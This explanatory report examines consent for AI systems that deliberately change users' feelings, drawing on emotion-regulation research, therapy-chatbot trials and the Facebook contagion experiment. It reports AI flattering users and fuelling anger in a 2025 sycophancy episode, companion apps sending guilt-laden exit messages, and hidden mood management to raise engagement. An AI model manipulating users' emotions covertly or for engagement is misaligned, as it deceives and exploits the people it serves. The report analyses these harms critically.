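# When an AI System May Deliberately Change a User's Emotional State

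## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Conversational AI systems change how their users feel, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. This matters most with AI companions, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants and which people use over many sessions, but general-purpose assistants also affect how users feel. Deliberate emotional influence is any action by an AI system, or design choice by its maker, intended to change what a user feels. It includes both a soothing reply to a frightened person and a reply meant to keep a lonely person online. The question is what consent, if any, makes such influence permissible.

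People already use AI systems for emotional relief. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from users who talk to AI to regulate their emotions, including one who found it helpful at hours such as 2 a.m., when no professional is available. Users' agreement to have their emotions changed is hard to interpret, because people decide partly based on their feelings. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that emotions direct attention and help form preferences, so a system that affects feelings also affects reasoning. A user may therefore agree while in a mood that the system helped produce.

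Ana, an invented user, will serve as a test case. She talks to an AI companion every day. Some nights she has panic attacks and tells the companion she wants it to calm her. Every year or two she also has an elated spell, in which she overspends and rejects advice. If the companion tried to calm her then, it would be acting against her stated wishes, but she might wish it had tried once she saw the bills.

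### Four distinctions

An AI system may deliberately try to produce a feeling in a user, or it may produce one as a by-product. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a research companion that does so deliberately. The system estimates the emotion behind a user's account of an event and picks a strategy, such as rethinking the event or shifting attention away from it. It then adjusts the conversation, the pace of its synthetic voice, the screen colour and an avatar's pulse to suit the emotional direction it has chosen. ChatGPT's behaviour in April 2025 was closer to a by-product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that unintentionally made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and reinforce negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes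 OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

If OpenAI had learned what the update did and kept it because angry users stayed longer, the anger would have changed from a by-product into an aim. Ifländer and colleagues similarly distinguish features that designers add to exploit users, such as false signs of intimacy, from exploitative patterns that emerge when a company optimises for engagement. Both can cause users the same harm, but a company can ask for consent only to effects it knows about.

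Influence may also be open or hidden. If Ana's companion tells her that it will slow its voice to help her settle, she can object. If it detects agitation in her typing and slows its voice without telling her, it is practising covert mood management, which is deliberate emotional influence whose aim or method is hidden from the user. Influence can also be partly hidden. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that people may know that something is influencing them without knowing how it affects them. They also give the example of a fitness assistant that misleads users by truthfully claiming to optimise for their health without disclosing that it also optimises for engagement.

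It also matters whether the user asked. Ana's message at night, "help me calm down", is a request, while a companion that turns cheerful because her last few messages were short is acting without one. Many real cases fall between these two. In the two-week trial of PAIR, the 19 participants who finished started 55 percent of the 1,093 sessions themselves, and the rest were morning check-ins and evening reflections scheduled by the study. The participants had agreed to the schedule, but they had not necessarily asked for help with a feeling on a given morning.

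Finally, the influence may benefit the user or the operator, the company that runs the system. Calming Ana so that she can sleep benefits Ana. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with funding from the AI company Inflection, describes influence that benefits the operator: a chatbot that collects data on users' mental states and sells it to advertisers without their knowledge, or that steers users toward products marketed as comfort items. A system that tracks a user's state can identify when that user is easiest to influence, and *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) warns that such a system can support welfare or extract engagement. Companion apps already do some of the latter, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents the emotionally loaded messages they send as users leave. Often both parties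 gain, as when a user sleeps better and renews her subscription. That seems unobjectionable until their interests conflict, for instance when Ana would do better to ring her sister than to keep typing.

These distinctions are independent of one another. For example, a companion could calm Ana secretly, without a request, and purely for her good. A similar case in medicine is a doctor who gives a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, to make a patient feel better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, prominent bioethicists condemn the deceptive use of placebos in ordinary care on grounds of consent, whatever good the placebo does. On that view, benefit to the user does not justify secrecy. Whether the secret calming is also manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers dispute.

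### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is agreement by a person who has been told what matters about a proposal (disclosure), understands it (understanding), is able to decide (capacity), is under no pressure (voluntariness) and may later change their mind (freedom to withdraw). Another reference article, *Informed Consent*, lists assent, the act of agreeing, instead of withdrawal. This report includes withdrawal because a single agreement would otherwise cover months of influence by an AI companion that someone uses every day.

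In medicine, these elements determine whether an act is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is impermissible without informed consent unless other people face severe danger. This holds even if the intervention would help her, or if she had repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind.

Disclosure means telling the person what is relevant to their choice. Courts have judged it by what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. The first test helps little with AI companions, because no profession has established customs for them. Under either of the other tests, Ana should probably learn that the system estimates her mood, what it does with the estimate, and whether the company earns more when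 she stays longer.

Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Many people who enter clinical trials read the consent forms and still believe the trial is meant for their own medical benefit, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. A similar misunderstanding seems likely with AI companions. A user may read that the product is commercial and still take each warm reply as evidence of concern for her. Some philosophers hold that consent is valid once a person has had a fair chance to understand, while others require that the person actually understand.

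A choice made under threat is not voluntary, but a choice can be voluntary without decent alternatives. A rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can still agree to the drug voluntarily, and nobody thinks the doctor wrongs her by supplying it. Similarly, even if Ana has nobody else to turn to at 2 a.m., that does not by itself make her request for calming involuntary. A lack of alternatives is more troubling when the party making the offer has unfairly narrowed the options. If the companion had spent a year discouraging Ana from confiding in friends, her lack of alternatives would count against the company.

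Freedom to withdraw is easiest to see in research, where participants may leave at any point. Quan and colleagues recruited 24 people for PAIR, of whom five withdrew, and paid participants in proportion to the part they completed. For Ana to be as free, she needs a way to stop the mood regulation and keep the companion. If she can stop it only by deleting a confidant she talks to every day, she is formally free to withdraw but probably won't.

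### Capacity comes and goes

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to express a choice. This definition follows the legal test in England and Wales, set out in section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under the Act, a person who lacks any one of these abilities is unable to make the decision, but she counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language.

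The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives a slightly different list that includes appreciation, which means the person must believe that the information applies to her. In one of its cases, an elderly woman with gangrenous feet can repeat her surgeons' warning that she may die unless they amputate, but she then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. Ana could fail in the same way during an elated spell. She may remember that the last spell ended in debt and still be certain that this one is different. The English test would presumably treat this as a failure to weigh the information.

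Clinicians judge capacity for a specific decision, at a particular time and in a particular context. A patient who is drowsy from a drug may still be able to decide between doses. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, gives the example of someone who can make simpler decisions but may be unable to decide about moving into a care home. During a panic attack, Ana can very likely agree to a breathing exercise, but she is in a poor position to weigh a new setting that lets the companion regulate her mood for the next six months. The next afternoon, she may be able to decide both.

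To guard against hasty findings of incapacity, neither an unusual choice nor a psychiatric diagnosis counts as proof, so Ana's overspending and rejection of advice are not enough. The assessor has to examine how she makes decisions, which is hard to do well, and then answer yes or no, because somebody has to make the final decision. Some theorists would require greater competence to refuse a safe and valuable treatment than to accept it, because they think a mistaken refusal does more harm. Critics reply that a person's ability does not change with the stakes, and that finding her competent is meant to let her choose either way. If the theorists are right, Ana could be competent to accept calming from her companion but not to refuse it, which would benefit a company that wants to calm her.

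Extensive psychological evidence shows that people are poor at predicting how a future state will feel, which further complicates decisions about one's own future feelings. The usual tests of capacity do not require accurate prediction, because that would disqualify nearly everyone. Poor prediction matters more for Ana than for most patients, since she would be authorising a change in how she feels.

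### Why medicine is a useful source

Doctors alter patients' states of mind on purpose, and they have written rules for when they may. They used to practice something close to covert mood management. The encyclopedia entry on consent quotes a passage from *Decorum*, a treatise in the Hippocratic collection of ancient Greek medical writings, which told doctors to "conceal most things from the patient" and to give orders with cheerfulness and serenity. Informed consent replaced that approach only during the twentieth century.

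Three medical practices are directly relevant to cases like Ana's. In palliative sedation, clinicians lower the consciousness of a patient with life-limiting disease when they cannot relieve the suffering any other way. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states while well how she wants others to treat her in a future mental health crisis. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, she also asks others to override the refusal she expects to make when the crisis comes.

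All of these assume that a clinician has examined the patient, which a chatbot doesn't do. PAIR worked only from text, including speech transcripts that didn't preserve tone of voice. Its estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant participants felt matched their own ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation for arousal, meaning how activated or calm a person feels, was 0.24. After giving guidance, PAIR rated participants about 1.1 points calmer on a nine-point scale than they rated themselves. One participant distinguished venting from being angry, a difference that the text didn't reliably show. Arousal is the most important thing to judge in a panic attack or an elated spell, and the trial admitted only people who were not in psychological or psychiatric treatment, so the errors with someone like Ana could well be larger. Voice and body sensors may reduce these errors.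 *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) proposes giving users a right to correct or reject a machine's reading of their emotions, and compares this to respect for autonomy in medicine. That right would help Ana on most days, but in an elated spell she would use it to reject a correct reading.

The company behind a chatbot also doesn't owe a doctor's duties by default. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reviews the laws that twelve US states have passed on companion chatbots. These laws commonly require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have protocols for crises, and commonly ban misrepresentations about licensed professional services. A company can meet these obligations without taking on a clinician's general duty to act in the patient's interest. Users may expect that duty anyway. Gabriel and colleagues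 note that people accept advertising from a seller, but doubt that this tolerance extends to a system that presents itself as a friend or a therapist.

The remaining difference is that chatbots usually act through words. Friends cheer each other up all day without asking permission, and a listener can ignore a sentence, whereas a patient cannot ignore a sedative. If consent exists to protect the body from unwanted contact, talking to someone does not require it. Philosophers test that idea by imagining a magic wand that cures an unwilling patient without breaking the skin. Anyone who thinks the cure still wrongs the patient needs an explanation other than physical contact, and that explanation might also apply to a chatbot. The wand case does not settle the matter, and the rule about consent exempts trivial interventions anyway, which would cover a single kind remark. But months of daily,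 calibrated mood regulation would be hard to call trivial. Some of what a companion does is also nonverbal. Ana can disagree with a sentence but not with a slower voice or a slower pulse on the screen, so in that respect these are closer to the drug.

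## How an AI system changes what a user feels

When an AI companion slows its voice to change how a user, Ana, feels, it has already estimated her emotional state and chosen both how to change it and by what means. It can then check her next message for an effect and try something else. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares this cycle to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and turns the heater on or off. Similarly, the system acts on a person, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg is concerned with advertising in smart glasses and wants regulators to ban such loops when they optimise persuasion, but the steps are the same when the aim is to help someone sleep. A homeowner sets the thermostat's target, but either the user or the company could set the companion's,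 and Ana can't tell which from the tone of its reply.

### Estimating the feeling

Systems can estimate emotion from words, tone of voice, facial expressions and bodily signals such as heart rhythm and skin conductance, according to the survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They usually output either a named emotion or a position on scales for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal. Some systems add a scale for dominance (how much in control the person feels).

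One difficulty is that the same event produces different feelings in different people. Rain may please a farmer and disappoint a child. People also disagree about which emotion to assign to an image. One image collection included only images on which a majority of annotators agreed about the emotion, which left about 26 percent of the candidates. A model trained on those images was presumably trained mostly on easy cases.

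PAIR's errors were mainly about arousal. Even when Quan and colleagues reduced the question to whether arousal was high or low, PAIR's answer matched the participant's in only 62 percent of sessions, compared with 55 percent expected by chance. Eight of the 19 participants said that it misjudged how strong their feelings were. One said it took her emotions "way too extreme", and she began to soften her wording to compensate. If Ana learned the same habit, the companion would have even less information about her state during a real panic attack.

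Users also cannot easily catch these errors. In the PAIR trial, how well understood participants felt had little to do with the accuracy of the estimates, which they never saw. They felt understood when the companion asked about the situation and acknowledged the emotion before it gave advice, and a system can do both even when it has misread the user.

### Choosing a response

Psychologist James Gross's process model of emotion regulation sorts the ways of changing an emotion by where they intervene as it develops. A person enters a situation, attends to part of it, interprets it and responds in feeling, body and behaviour. Someone can also change the situation itself, which makes five places to intervene.

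| Stage | What changes | Something a chatbot can say or do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Whether she enters the situation | Suggest that Ana leave her bank statement until morning |
| Situation modification | The situation itself | Suggest starting with the easiest part of a task |
| Attentional deployment | What she attends to | Suggest a snack break |
| Cognitive change (reappraisal) | What she takes the situation to mean | Weigh her self-blame against the work she has finished |
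| Response modulation | The response already under way | Lead a breathing exercise before an exam |

Participants recognised the last four examples in PAIR's guidance. PAIR leaves out situation selection because its users have already chosen an event to talk about when they come to it.

PAIR chooses among the other four based mainly on how intense the feeling is and how much control the user has over its cause. For mild feelings, it favours changing the situation if the user can control the cause and reappraisal if they can't. For intense feelings, it favours shifting attention if the user can control the cause and working on the response itself if they can't. Timing can override these rules, with PAIR favouring practical action when the event is still to come. Under this scheme, a panic attack would probably call for breathing exercises. But an error in the first step carries over into this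 one. If the system mistook Ana's panic for mild worry, it would start discussing her interpretation of events when she can hardly follow a sentence.

Participants' gains in valence did not differ detectably between the four strategies. Because PAIR matched strategies to circumstances, this could mean that the matching was good or that the choice of strategy hardly matters.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores chatbots on emotional companionship, turns Gross's stages into marking criteria. The lowest score goes to replies such as "cheer up", replies that push a strategy regardless of the user's state, and replies that offer no help when she has asked for it. A top-scoring reply fits the user's current state, invites her to try something and switches approach if it doesn't work. The benchmark treats staying with a feeling as a separate skill, for moments when the user does not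 want it changed. Chatbots can miss those moments. One PAIR participant said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you."

Gross wrote about people managing their own emotions. People also constantly manage each other's, which psychologists call interpersonal emotion regulation. *ER-EDF* (2026), which proposes a method for generating empathetic speech, gives the examples of calming someone, validating what they feel and sharing a good mood. It also describes Gross's later, extended model, which has three stages: identification (deciding whether a feeling needs regulating and how), selection of a strategy, and implementation.

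When Ana calms herself, she decides that her mood needs to change, chooses how to change it, and then does so. When she types "help me calm down", she has made the first decision and leaves the other two steps to her AI companion. If the companion turns cheerful because her messages were short, it has taken over all three steps. Friends do this too, and they can get it wrong, but the companion applies one set of rules to millions of people.

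### Delivering the response and following up

In a PAIR conversation, the companion explores the user's situation, offers comfort and then suggests something to do, usually in about ten turns. The median session lasted under three minutes. Some suggestions were impractical. One participant could not get the recommended drink at 5 a.m., and another had a minute to spare, which was not enough for a walk. Quan and colleagues later asked whether people had acted on the guidance. In 24 of 44 answers, people said they had tried it with a good result, and in eight they said they had not tried it. In the other 12, people reported mixed or partial results, had planned the action anyway or could not remember the suggestion.

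After each conversation, PAIR estimates the user's state again from the transcript. Its tendency to rate people as calmer than they feel matters most at this step, because a companion with that fault would stop soothing Ana while she was still agitated and would record the technique as a success.

The record was unreliable. PAIR carries a summary of at most 150 words from one day to the next, containing recurring themes, the two latest corrections and a line on each of the previous four days. Twelve of the 19 participants said PAIR forgot things, and a companion with this problem might never ask in the morning how the night went. Nine participants said their corrections did not last, or that they eventually gave up correcting it.

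Even a chatbot with a good memory would still have to interpret silence. Over the two weeks, participants' accounts of events became about 3.4 percent shorter each day while their ratings of helpfulness rose. Some had learned how little the companion needed to be told, but one shared less because the advice kept repeating. These reasons look much the same in a usage log. If Ana stops typing at 3 a.m., she may have fallen asleep or given up, and a chatbot that waits for her to return will not find out which until she does.

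### How users describe it

The Reddit posts in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* describe chatbots that validate people's feelings, prompt them to reflect and keep them company. People use them to work through emotions and rehearse difficult conversations. They like being anonymous, not being judged and not having to give anything back. Some posters worry that support turns into dependence and that validation can confirm a delusion. People who post about their chatbots on Reddit may not resemble other users, so the posts show what kinds of experience exist but not how common they are.

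PAIR's participants gave similar accounts. Nine valued having a listener to whom they owed little. One said the companion "will always answer you." Four described it as a friend, and one missed talking to it the day after the study ended. Another said writing a problem down made it feel smaller. That benefit might not require an AI system, so the choice of comparison group matters a great deal in the trials.

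### What the trials measured

Researchers at Dartmouth College built a therapy chatbot called Therabot and tested it in a trial of 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, describes the trial, in which participants were randomly assigned to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression. That fall is measured from their own starting point, and depressed people often improve somewhat while they wait, so part of it would probably have happened anyway.

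Comparison with a waiting list also doesn't show why the treated group did better. They had the chatbot, but they also had something to do every day and a reason to expect improvement, either of which could have helped. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, describes Therabot's results as encouraging and recommends larger trials in which the comparison group gets some active treatment.

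*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes a trial of Kai, a conversational AI platform. Researchers in Israel randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, reports that Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Because these differences are nearly identical, group therapy seems to have done no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive. Kai still did better than the waiting list, though Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* calls the improvements modest.

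Neither trial shows whether a chatbot needs to be designed for therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention in 147 adults over three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved by a little under half a standard deviation more than the group with no intervention. There was no significant benefit on a second depression measure or on the measures of anxiety and well-being. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT on any measure, and fewer of its users finished their sessions (39 percent against 62 percent).

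Perhaps most of the benefit comes from what both chatbots offer, such as a chance to put a problem into words and an attentive reply. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between them, and a still smaller trial did find a difference. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to plain GPT-4, to GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, or to a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell most in the group whose chatbot had the supportive instructions.

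*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies but had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight. The benefits may also fade. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term effects on symptoms of both depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects, though most of those trials did not follow people beyond eight weeks.

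This evidence doesn't directly show whether a companion can calm Ana within twenty minutes on a bad night, because anxiety questionnaires typically cover the past two weeks. PAIR is more relevant because participants rated themselves just before and just after each conversation. When they started out anxious, valence rose by about 1.9 points on the nine-point scale and arousal fell by about 0.5. When they started out dejected, valence rose by 1.2 and arousal rose by 0.8, so the conversations weren't simply sedating them. However, the study had no comparison group, and the improvement could reflect the tendency of people who begin a session feeling unusually bad to return towards their average. Consistent with that explanation, sessions that began in a good mood ended in a very slightly lower one.

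### Reasons, and influence that works without them

Suppose Ana thinks her day was a disaster, and her AI companion points out that she finished two of the three things she had planned. If she feels better, it is because she accepted a reason she could check. She could also have replied that the third thing was the only one that mattered. This kind of reappraisal influences her through reasons. A slower voice or a softened image may also help her, but neither makes a claim that she could dispute.

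Gross's stages don't correspond neatly to this difference. A breathing exercise acts on the body, but Ana can hear what it is for and decide whether to do it. Distraction can be an open suggestion ("shall we talk about something else for a while?") or a silent change of subject. Reappraisal can rest on a bad reason, as when a companion that has no idea whether anybody noticed her mistake assures her that nobody did. Flattery resembles a reason because a compliment can be true or false, but it may please her whether or not she believes it. It is more useful to ask whether a particular influence would still work if she examined it and found no good reason behind it.

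The largest experiment on an AI system's manner comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

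After a conversation, people who talked to the warmer versions felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people who talked to the colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also found the warmer versions more likeable and engaging, though not more helpful. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ in emotional or social health. However, people with the warmer versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and more desire for AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions attracted people most, and the warmest version put some people off.

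Besides using a warmer tone, the warmer versions in this experiment joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and a user could dispute a claim like that. The experiment therefore does not isolate influence that works without giving reasons, but it comes fairly close, because users liked the warmer versions more although they could identify no extra help from them. Even among participants whose model had no access to their earlier chats, those with warmer versions rated it 13 points higher for personalisation. The model's manner made them feel that it was responding to them in particular.

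The experiment doesn't contradict the therapy trials, because it compared warm AI with cold AI in people who mostly had no disorder. But it suggests that a good mood after a conversation is weak evidence of lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when a warm manner appeals most. This is Rosenberg's loop on a longer timescale, in which training adjusts the AI's behavior and nobody checks on the user a month later.

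An AI system can also change what a user feels without making any claim, by altering the colours of an image. *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt, 2026) describes an Android app that changes the emotional intensity of Instagram videos as they play. A small neural network analyses one frame in every sixty and predicts how to adjust exposure, saturation, contrast, colour, sharpness and blur to shift arousal by a chosen amount. The app applies these settings to the whole picture and changes them gradually to avoid visible jumps. To lower arousal, it mutes the colours. The app is meant to help people spend less time scrolling without locking them out.

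The measured effect is small. Researchers showed 54 people 12 still images from Instagram, each in its original form, in greyscale and at three strengths of the filter. The weakest filter lowered average arousal ratings from 4.55 to 4.36. Greyscale, which phones already offer as a well-being setting, lowered them to 4.19. The difference between greyscale and the filter was not statistically significant, and people thought the greyscale pictures looked worse. The filter also made the images slightly less pleasant. The study did not test video or whether people scrolled less, although Rochi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a much slower editing method reduced time on a social media feed.

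Only the user can switch the filter on or off, the app shows when it is active, and all processing happens on her phone so that no third party can control it. She therefore has her own reason for using it, as with the breathing exercise, even though the filter itself gives her no reason to feel differently. But the technique also works without the app's safeguards. The network learned during training to raise arousal as well as lower it, and the setting that raises it shifts pictures towards saturated pink. Rochi and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to raise viewers' arousal without their knowledge and keep them watching. Participants in the study rated the filtered images as lower in quality, but they also saw the originals. It is untested whether a person who saw only the altered version would notice anything.

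## Consent at the time, and what it covers

Someone who turns on the Instagram filter has made a clear choice, but most users of AI systems have agreed to something much vaguer. When Ana opens an account, she accepts the company's terms of service. The company may also show her a specific opt-in, a separate screen asking whether the system may try to change her mood. Or she may type "help me calm down" during a conversation.

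To consent, Ana would need to know how the system uses its estimate of her mood, whether the company profits, what the system will try to make her feel, what regular use tends to do to people, and how to stop it. A company could put all of this in its terms of service. Facebook included almost none of it in the best-known case of a company relying on its terms for consent.

### Terms of service and the Facebook experiment

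For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw on its site to learn whether their friends' emotions would spread to them. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with two researchers from Cornell University, and they published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

An experiment on Facebook's News Feed, which shows each user a selection of friends' posts, showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time the feed loaded, a post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Each half of the experiment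 needed its own comparison group because 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 percent a negative one.

The researchers then counted emotional words in what users wrote. When the feed held fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it held fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across the site in early 2013. But they measured words, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The evidence that Facebook changed anyone's mood is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The experiment was still an attempt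 to influence users' feelings without their knowledge.

The paper said the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts, "constituting informed consent for this research." The privacy group EPIC points out that the policy did not mention research at the time. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The company replied that its policy gave consent whether or not it used that word (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*).

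That reply fails on nearly every element of informed consent. Users did not know what would happen, so they could not understand it or withdraw from it. An earlier mention of "research" would hardly have helped, because nobody could infer from it that their feed might become gloomier. Length is also an obstacle, since LinkedIn users would have had to read 46 pages to learn that the company could experiment on them, according to the Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*.

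Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on research with human subjects, and he stood by the decision to publish. But he expressed concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Fortune (2014) reported that Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, apologised for how the company had communicated the study.

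*Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) quotes Kramer defending the purpose of the research. He said the team wanted to test a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and was also concerned that friends' negativity might drive people away from Facebook. So the study served both the users and the company. BioEdge reports that several bioethicists argued in *Nature* that the study was no different from Facebook's usual practice. Facebook had always selected what appeared in the feed, and was already doing so to keep people on the site.

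The legal scholar Michelle Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, developed this into a general argument. In her example, a chief executive suspects that employees would save more for retirement if they knew what their peers saved. Few people would object if the executive sent everyone a letter with that information on a hunch, but if she sent it to a random half to find out whether it works, people would complain that she was experimenting on them without consent. Meyer thinks this reaction is an illusion, because the untested policy exposes more people to the same unknown effects. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) adds that the outcry creates a bad incentive, because a company that publishes its findings attracts criticism, while one that runs tests purely for profit and keeps the results private does not.

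Meyer defends only low-risk experiments that study how a practice affects the people subject to it, when asking them first would spoil the results. She excludes experiments meant to extract money from users. She also thinks the Facebook researchers should have sought ethics review and told users afterwards.

Her argument is convincing about letters, but it assumes that sending either letter to everybody would be acceptable. That assumption is in dispute when a company tunes an AI companion to keep its users cheerful. If a brisk manner and a gentle one are both permissible, the company may well be right to test which serves users better, but the test cannot make either of them permissible.

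Today's companion apps rely on terms that are no more informative. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) finds that the privacy policies and terms of six romantic AI platforms give broad permission to store and analyse users' intimate disclosures and to train models on them. A user who accepts these terms has consented, at most, to what happens to her data. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested the five most popular companion apps and recorded 87 instances of misleading, hidden or delayed information. One of the five, Replika, is advertised as improving mental well-being. A user might reasonably understand from this that the app will try to make her feel better, but the claim doesn't tell her how, or what else the app is designed to do.

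### Opting in, and asking

A specific opt-in separates permission to influence feelings from everything else in the terms. North Carolina legislators have proposed something close to this. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) explain in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* that the bill would have users acknowledge that a companion is a statistical model that mimics conversation and feels no emotion. That would correct a misunderstanding about what the companion is, but Ana also needs to know what it will do to her. They also note that knowing a system is artificial can increase users' trust and make them disclose more, particularly if they are socially anxious.

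On a better consent screen, the company might tell Ana that when she seems anxious at night, the system will slow its voice and suggest breathing exercises. It would also tell her that it keeps a record of her moods, that people who discuss personal matters with AI tend to become somewhat more inclined to do so again, and that she can turn the feature off without losing her conversations. This would take perhaps eighty words. Ana could disagree with any part of it, and the company would have to decide what it was trying to do before writing the text.

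An opt-in is weak because the user answers it once, usually before she has experienced what she is agreeing to. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, draws on a survey of 344 users of the role-play platform Character.AI and proposes "dynamic consent scaffolding", along with prompts for users to reflect on the relationship. Whatever form it takes, consent that changes with the relationship suits an AI companion better than a single answer on the first day.

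A request in the conversation is more timely than either. By saying "Help me calm down", Ana specifies which feeling she wants to change, in which direction and when. Her request covers the breathing exercise and probably a gentler tone for the next half hour. It does not cover calming her the following Tuesday, when she is angry with her manager and has good reason to be. Making the request also doesn't teach her how the system works or who benefits, so a request works best when she has already learned both through an opt-in.

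Some evidence also suggests that support works less well on people who did not want it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. A language model scored the AI's messages as about equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the messages.

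The researchers assigned partners at random but could not do the same with people's preferences. People who chose AI already thought it less judgmental, so that belief, rather than the choice itself, may be what helped. Either way, a company cannot assume that benefits found among people who sought out AI support will extend to people who receive it unasked.

### Implied consent

If Ana tells her sister about a bad day and her sister makes a joke to change Ana's mood, Ana would find it odd if her sister asked permission first. The natural explanation is implied consent. Ana knows how her sister usually responds to such things, and by telling her she accepts that response.

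Much of this also applies to AI systems. When Ana tells a chatbot about her day, she expects a sympathetic reply. The chatbot also has no neutral option, because a flat reply to an upset person affects her too, as the UK experiment on chatbot warmth suggests. It would be unreasonable to require an opt-in before a chatbot may write "that sounds exhausting".

Unlike a friend who cares about Ana, a company may want her money, but that motive does not by itself cancel implied consent when everybody knows about it and the influence is slight. Hotel receptionists, for example, are paid to be pleasant, and guests don't feel wronged by the smile. But guests would be surprised if a receptionist kept a record of their moods or tried out different greetings to see which one kept them in the lobby longest, and implied consent does not cover what would surprise them.

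Implied consent depends on what people expect, and many users evidently did not expect Facebook to adjust the emotional content of their feeds as a test. The public reaction to the experiment is evidence of this, even if Meyer is right that much of the outrage was confused. Facebook might have had some other justification, but it could not claim that these users had tacitly agreed.

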